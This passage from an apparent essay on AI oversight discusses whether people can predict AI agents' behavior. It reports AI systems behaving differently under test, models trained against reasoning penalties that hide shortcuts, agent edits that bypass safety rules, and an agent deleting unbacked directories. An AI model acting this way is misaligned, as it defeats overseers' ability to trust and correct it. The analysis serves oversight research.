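Jones and colleagues assume that the requests in the test resemble those the model will receive in use. Anyone who uses a person's test score to judge how well they will predict the model later makes the same assumption. It can fail when customers bring new problems or when the developer updates the system. Some AI systems also behave differently in tests, so people who predict them well there may be wrong about them in ordinary use.

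Testers can reduce this problem by choosing cases unlike the ones people learned from, and by repeating the test after each update. A company can also restrict the system to the conditions it has tested, which is the purpose of a validity envelope, but someone has to notice when the system leaves that envelope.

Some evidence suggests that patterns in capable models' behavior carry over from one subject to another. Smolin and Wilder used some of a model's answers to infer how strongly it believed something, and then used this to predict its other answers. They also tested their statistical program on subjects it had not been trained on. They trained it on two of three areas (kidney-disease screening, the party game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments) and used it to predict answers in the third. The predictions accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of the variation in the most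 capable models' answers, but were much less accurate for weaker models.

This is encouraging, but the new conditions were not very different from the old ones. Every case involved a yes-or-no question, such as whether a player was the werewolf, and the program still needed some of the model's answers about each new case. An overseer would face a much larger change if their agent moved from writing reports to managing a bank account.

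### Right predictions for the wrong reason

Some participants in Baer and colleagues' study predicted an AI's behavior well but named the wrong rule. An overseer in the same position may have no warning before their predictions fail.

One of Yan's cases shows how this could happen at work. A Claude Code user kept safety rules in a project subfolder. The agent loaded them only when it opened a file with one specific tool, but the user expected it to follow them whenever it worked in that subfolder. While the agent used that tool, the user's belief would have given correct predictions. But in automatic mode, the agent had instructions to prefer shell commands, which are text instructions to the operating system, and edits made that way bypassed the rules. One edit put an invisible character into a file, and the user noticed days later, after the corrupted file had reached the backups.

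The rules in this case loaded as their developers had designed them to, so nothing was broken in the narrow sense. In 17 of Yan's 30 cases, a control existed but the user could not see what it covered or which part of the agent enforced it. In only three cases, the user understood a control correctly and found that it failed.

A well-chosen prediction question can expose this kind of mistake. For example, a tester could ask whether the rules apply to a file that the agent edits with a shell command. But as with the .gitignore mistake, the tester must first suspect that the choice of tool affects whether the rules apply.

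How much a wrong explanation matters also depends on the overseer's job. A manager who decides which folders an agent may use can rely on a crude rule that works while conditions stay the same. An engineer who has to fix the agent needs the real cause, and can't safely rely on the model's own explanation for it. In Mayne and colleagues' study, for 5% to 15% of the models' explanations of themselves, all five predictors made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation.

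### Systems that are abler than their overseers

If you could predict every move of a chess program, you could play as well as it does by making the same moves. A weaker player therefore cannot predict all the moves of a much stronger one, but can still predict with confidence who will win. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, calls this combination Vingean uncertainty, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. As a system becomes more capable, an observer becomes less sure of its individual actions but more sure of the result.

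If a measure requires people to predict a system's exact outputs, low scores might mean that users misunderstand the system, or only that it is better at the task than they are. Asking users to predict results instead of exact outputs avoids this problem. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a company that asks a language model for a marketing speech. The company may want to be surprised by the wording, but it can still predict whether the speech will follow the outline, avoid offensive content and persuade customers.

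Predicting the result of a more capable system's actions depends on knowing its goal. People can predict that a strong chess program will beat them because they know it plays to win. If an agent has a different goal from the one its overseer assumes, its greater ability makes it more likely to achieve that goal, and the overseer will predict the wrong result. The prediction is therefore only as reliable as the evidence about the goal.

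The most capable models in Smolin and Wilder's study were also the easiest to predict from their other answers, so greater ability does not make every kind of behavior harder to predict.

People can also check some outputs that they couldn't have predicted. For example, if an AI system writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a program called a proof checker can verify every logical step.

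A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but mathematicians still have to make sure that the statement means what they think it does. Few other tasks have a check this strict. No program can certify, for example, that career advice is wise or that a news summary is fair.

Timing also matters, because people can take as long as they need to check a proof before using it, while an agent's actions take effect at once. In another of Yan's cases, a Claude Code agent tried to move some folders, failed, and then deleted the originals. The user lost five project directories that had no backup. Checking the result would not have prevented the loss, so the user needed either to predict the deletion or to have a control that blocked it.

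### When the measure becomes a target

People can game almost any measure once something important depends on it. A developer who had to reach a certain prediction score could test users on easy cases, teach them the test questions, or make the system worse in a way that makes it more predictable, such as having a hiring system reject everyone.

Training an AI system against a measure can have a similar effect without anyone intending it. Suppose developers penalize a model whenever the reasoning it writes before answering mentions a shortcut, such as copying an answer instead of working it out. The model could avoid the penalty by no longer taking shortcuts or by taking them without mentioning them. An overseer who judged it by its written reasoning would see the same improvement in both cases.

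Something similar could happen if developers trained models to produce explanations that raised users' prediction scores. The explanations might come to cover only the kinds of questions in the test.

A prediction test has the advantage of comparing what users expect with what the system does. Suppose users read the model's reasoning, see no mention of shortcuts and predict that it will take none. If the tester can detect unmentioned shortcuts, the users' scores will fall as the model takes more of them. If the tester also relies on the written reasoning, the scores will stay high even when the users' predictions are wrong.

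To limit gaming, someone other than the developer could write the questions, keep them secret and replace them regularly. Developers could also avoid training on the test score, so that it remains an independent check on whatever measure they do use in training.

### What else an overseer could aim for

Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, divide understanding into six groups of abilities, which they illustrate with an AI system that ranks job applicants.

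| Ability | Example |
|---|---|
| Recognizing | A hiring manager can tell that the output places an applicant tenth |
| Assessing | A rejected applicant can judge whether the decision was unfair |
| Predicting | A careers consultant can tell that an applicant will rank highly |
| Intervening | A developer can change the system to make it fairer |
| Explaining | Someone can describe how the applicant's education affected her rank |
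| Designing | A developer can specify a system that meets given standards of accuracy and fairness |

Abilities further down the table tend to be harder to acquire, though explaining and intervening are on the same level. People can have one ability without those above it. Someone who can explain how the system ranks applicants may know too little about the job to judge whether the ranking is sensible. Someone else may notice a bad ranking they could not have predicted.

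Speith and colleagues criticize calls for "sufficient understanding" that don't specify who needs to understand what. An applicant who suspects discrimination needs to assess one decision. An auditor has to assess the system's overall record and predict whether it will remain fair. A developer who finds the system unfair has to know how to change it.

#### Spotting errors

People who see an output before it takes effect mainly need to spot its errors, which depends heavily on knowing the subject. Sterz and colleagues expect a doctor with long experience of a disease to notice a wrong diagnosis more reliably than a doctor with little. They suggest training overseers on examples of the system's mistakes and having them reach their own view before they see its answer.

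These measures take time, and a busy overseer can't examine every output. A program could select the ones that need review, for example by leaving out clearly fair evaluations of job applicants. The overseer would then miss any errors in the outputs the program left out, so someone should also check a random sample of those outputs.

#### Knowing when one cannot predict

An overseer who can tell which of their predictions are unreliable can be more useful than one who predicts slightly better. Suppose two people each make 100 predictions and get 80 right. One is confident in all of them, while the other marks 25 as unsure, including 18 of their 20 mistakes. Of the second person's other 75 predictions, 73 are right, or about 97%. A company could let the AI handle those 75 cases and have someone check the other 25. Because both people have the same overall accuracy, a test must record confidence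 or let people decline to answer to show the difference between them.

A system can use the same principle to decide when to ask for help. Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, in which a system gives a set of possible answers that will contain the right one with at least a chosen probability. The system acts on its own if the set has only one answer, and a person chooses if there are several. On some tasks, people and the system together were more accurate when people could choose only from this set. But the guarantee holds only on average across cases, so it doesn't ensure that a particular case is safe.

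#### Understanding mechanisms

Knowing how a system works is most valuable when conditions change or when someone has to repair it. The Claude Code user who knew how the agent loaded safety rules could have foreseen that shell commands would bypass them without having seen it happen. This knowledge is also the hardest to acquire. A person can learn every step of a small decision tree, but nobody can explain a large language model that completely, and a partial explanation may leave out the part that matters.

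Some researchers conclude that people should use simpler systems when the stakes are high. Speith and colleagues cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that developers can build understandable models for most problems, given enough time and expertise. Such models are an option for scoring loan applications, but none can yet replace an agent that writes software. Overseers of these agents need more limited mechanistic knowledge, covering the permissions, the safety rules and the tools that can bypass them.

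#### Predicting what the controls will do

An overseer also has to predict the effects of their own actions. In one of Yan's cases, a Codex user repeatedly pressed a Continue button after a safety block, and the agent stopped in the same way 15 times. In another, one part of the software reported an error although another part had already made the change, so trying again created duplicate work. A user could know how the agent ordinarily behaves and still fail to predict either result.

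Yan recommends that developers show where each permission applies, what a stop has stopped, and which version of the work a recovery will restore. A prediction test could check whether these displays succeed. The tester would interrupt an agent partway through a task and ask the overseer which changes the agent had made, whether anything was still running, and what would happen if they pressed Continue.
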